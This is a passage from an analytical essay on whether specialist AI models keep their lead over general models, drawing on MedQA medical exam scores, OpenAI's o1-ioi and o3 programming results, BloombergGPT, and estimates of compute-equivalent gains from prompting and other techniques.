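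Specialist models also gain from better methods after their first test. Med-Gemini scored 87.2% without web search, three points below GPT-4 with Medprompt, and 91.1% after four rounds of search. A delay in finding good methods hurts a general model's ranking only when its rival's developers have already found good methods for their own model, as Google had for Med-PaLM 2.

The pattern may be specific to exams. Wide reading helps on MedQA, and companies train general models on enormous amounts of text. A medical model may have little advantage on a test whose subject matter is already in textbooks and on websites. The dated scores in the table all come from the same exam, so testing this idea requires results from tasks that depend less on reading.

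Specialist training seems to matter more when general training data contains few examples of the material. Saab and colleagues report that Med-Gemini set records on three sets of medical picture questions without any fine-tuning on images. For electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, the team added a component designed to read the signal. The resulting model scored 57.7%, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4 combined with a separate network for reading the traces. Med-PaLM M, an older Google medical model, still outperformed Med-Gemini on two other sets, one of skin photographs and one of radiology images.

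### Do specialists lose their lead in other fields?

Competitive programming is a useful comparison because it demands more than recall. Contestants have to invent an algorithm and write a program that passes hidden tests within time and memory limits. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared its general models with o1-ioi, a version of o1 it had specialized for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students.

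OpenAI specialized o1 in two ways. It gave the model more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and its engineers designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

1. Divide each problem into the parts that earn separate marks.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each part.
3. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has made up, and group those that give the same outputs.
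4. Rank the groups, partly by how their programs do on the available tests.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest parts.

OpenAI measured the effect on problems from CodeForces, a website that runs contests and rates the people who enter them:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
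| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialization raised o1's rating by 541 points, 134 from training and 407 from the procedure for choosing programs. Then o3, a general model, scored 510 points higher than the specialist without using that procedure.

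OpenAI's general model o3 also overtook its specialist, o1-ioi, on the IOI problems. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the middle of the human field. Fifty submissions picked at random would have averaged 156. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The contest took place in September 2024 and the paper came out in February 2025, so the specialist's advantage over OpenAI's own general models lasted five months at most.

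The result also shows how a general model can absorb a specialist's methods. OpenAI's engineers had designed o1-ioi's system to check programs against one another. During training, o3 learned a version of this without engineers specifying it. When a solution is hard to verify, it often writes a second program that is simple but slow and compares the outputs. Similarly, in medicine, Medprompt's most valuable component, written reasoning, became part of o1-preview's training.

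o3 is a generalist in the sense that it uses no strategy that people wrote for contests, but OpenAI trained it with much more reinforcement learning than o1 and has not published how much of that training involved programming. OpenAI also used a later version of o3 on the IOI problems than on CodeForces. Still, the same company built both systems, which avoids a difficulty in every comparison between Google's medical models and GPT-4.

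Developers still build specialist models for programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, published in September 2026, describes a full program of contest training, with curated problems, artificially generated solutions and rewards for code that runs correctly. The models were tested on problems from the 2025 and 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). A new specialist can be worth building even after a general model has overtaken an earlier one, especially for a team that can't use or afford the strongest general model.

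The same thing happened faster in finance, where the specialist model had hardly any lead. When Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in March 2023, GPT-4 was already out. BloombergGPT had 50 billion parameters and was trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. In later tests, GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tasks that allowed a comparison, with no known finance-specific training. BloombergGPT was probably also much smaller than GPT-4, so its defeat is better evidence of the effect of scale than of the value of financial text.

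Predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape is different, because a language model can read every paper about proteins without learning to calculate the positions of thousands of atoms. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict that shape from the sequence of the protein's building blocks. It designed the network around the geometry of the problem and trained it on structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. AlphaFold won an international contest decisively in 2020, and its successor, AlphaFold 3, is also a dedicated system.

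Saab and colleagues found the same limit when they tested a language model on genetics. With web search, Med-Gemini scored 100% at converting gene names from one format to another. It scored 0% at finding where a stretch of DNA belongs in the human genome, and the best earlier language model scored only 7%. Dedicated programs have matched DNA sequences for decades. A general model could run one of those programs as a tool, but the program would still do the specialist work.

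General models have overtaken specialist ones in programming as well as on medical exams. This pattern seems strongest where the task is in text or code and training can draw on many examples with checkable answers. It is weak where the task uses a form of data that is rare in general models' training data.

### What does a first score tell a forecaster?

In March 2023, the published scores were 85% for Med-PaLM 2 and 81.4% for GPT-4. Researchers had tested GPT-4 with only the simplest prompts, so the gap of about four points was not a reliable measure of how much medical training helped.

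Nori and colleagues wrote in March that better prompting and fine-tuning were "very likely" to raise GPT-4's scores significantly, and eight months later they showed that better prompting did. A model's score at release is best read as a lower bound on what it can do on that test, but not on how useful it will be to a doctor.

How much should a forecaster add? The MedQA results give four examples of what extra methods contributed once a model was already in use:

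| Model | Method added | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | Chains of thought, vote of 11 | 60.3% | 67.6% | 18% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Ensemble refinement | 79.7% | 85.4% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | Rest of Medprompt | 83.9% | 90.2% | 39% |
| Med-Gemini | Web search | 87.2% | 91.1% | 30% |

In March 2023, only the Flan-PaLM result was available. A forecast that removed 18% of GPT-4's errors would have raised its score from 81.4% to 84.8%. The actual score in November was 90.2%, or perhaps 87.7% without a newer version of GPT-4. The forecast would have been too low but much closer than 81.4%, and it would have put GPT-4 level with the score Google had just announced.

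The gap between first and best scores may be smaller for models that reason without being told to, since o1-preview needed only a plain prompt to score 96.0%. But a gap remains on harder tests. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raised gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's downloadable model, to gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI without changing the model's weights. The method generates many programs, groups them by behavior, ranks the groups and submits programs from each group in turn.

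### Measuring the gain in training compute

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains on different tests. Five points might be easy to gain on one and nearly impossible on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, to get the same improvement without the new technique:

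compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute that went into the model, and C′ is the compute a model without the technique would need to match its improved score. If C′ is five times C, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results. These are some of their figures:

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times as much |
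| Chain of thought | Mathematical word problems | About 9 | Up to 10 times |
| Training to use a web browser | Answering factual questions | About 13 | No change |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Mathematics | Over 26 | About 200 times |

Most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and those that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But the gains are narrow. Using a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic, whereas more training usually makes it better at everything. The gain from a single technique can also vary widely between tests. Solved examples were worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on SuperGLUE, but only about a twofold increase on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

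Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, from cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. But people who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it works, which would push the estimates up. The researchers found smaller gains from chain of thought in more recent models than in the original experiments.

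MedQA allows a rough calculation of the same kind. Google trained every size of PaLM on the same amount of text, so training compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion, an increase of 8.7 times, raised Flan-PaLM's score by 14.2 points. Chains of thought and voting then added 7.3 points. If the score rises by equal amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the gain is

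8.7^(7.3 / 14.2) ≈ 3

An estimate for Medprompt is less certain, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Davidson and colleagues assume it was about ten times that of GPT-3.5, its predecessor. With five plain examples, GPT-3.5 scored 53.6% on MedQA and GPT-4 scored 81.4%, a difference of 27.8 points. Medprompt added 6.3 points to GPT-4's score with five plain examples, which is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(6.3 / 27.8), or about 1.7. Points are harder to gain near the top of a test. Calculating with the odds of a right answer allows for this and gives a factor of about 2.7. Both figures are probably too low, because they are based on attributing the whole difference between the two models to compute, even though better data or training methods may have contributed.

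A factor of two or three is less than most of Davidson and colleagues' estimates. That is plausible for an exam that depends so much on knowledge, since reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. The saving is still large. Davidson and colleagues put the original training at about $50 million, so doubling or tripling the compute for a model like GPT-4 would have cost tens of millions of dollars, while a prompt costs users a few cents per question.

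Because such gains cost little, people outside the company that trained a model can find them, and the company can't fully predict them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer when developers test for dangerous abilities, with protective measures starting below the level considered hazardous to leave room for improvements after release. Medprompt appeared about eight months after GPT-4's release, which suggests that a single test on release day is too early to show how large the buffer should be.

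### Why the lead times may not generalize

Google built every specialist model in the dated table, and OpenAI built every general model that broke a specialist's record. The specialists' short leads may therefore show only that OpenAI had stronger general models than Google for most of this period. This is hard to check because the figures for training compute are missing.

How long a specialist model appears to stay ahead also depends on when people test and publish. Microsoft had an interest in showing what GPT-4 could do, and Google had the same interest in its medical models. A less popular exam might have gone a year without a new result, which would have made the specialist's lead look longer. MedQA can add little more evidence on this question, because o1-preview scored close to the maximum that the exam's flawed answer key allows.

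AI also progresses at different speeds in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares AI systems by the length of task they can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Tesla's self-driving software, that length doubled about every 20 months, more slowly than in the other fields METR studied. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI passed expert standards quickly between 2023 and 2026 on tasks with clear limits and answers that can be scored. Licensing exams are tasks of this kind, so specialist models will probably stay ahead for longer in messier work than they did on MedQA.

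The most serious problem is that discussions of how specialists get overtaken rarely include the specialists that stay ahead. Medprompt became well known because a general model won when many people expected it to lose. The paper would have attracted less notice if GPT-4 had stopped at 86%, and BloombergGPT would be less well known if GPT-4 had not beaten it. The medical products that led on NOHARM in July 2026 should also be considered, though nobody can yet say how long their lead will last.

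Leaving out leads that haven't ended makes the average too short. For example, leads of three, eight and five months average just over five months, but including a fourth that has lasted six years so far raises the average to at least 22 months. A sound estimate would start from a list of fields chosen in advance, record every specialist that took the lead, and follow each one for the same length of time, whether or not a general model caught up.
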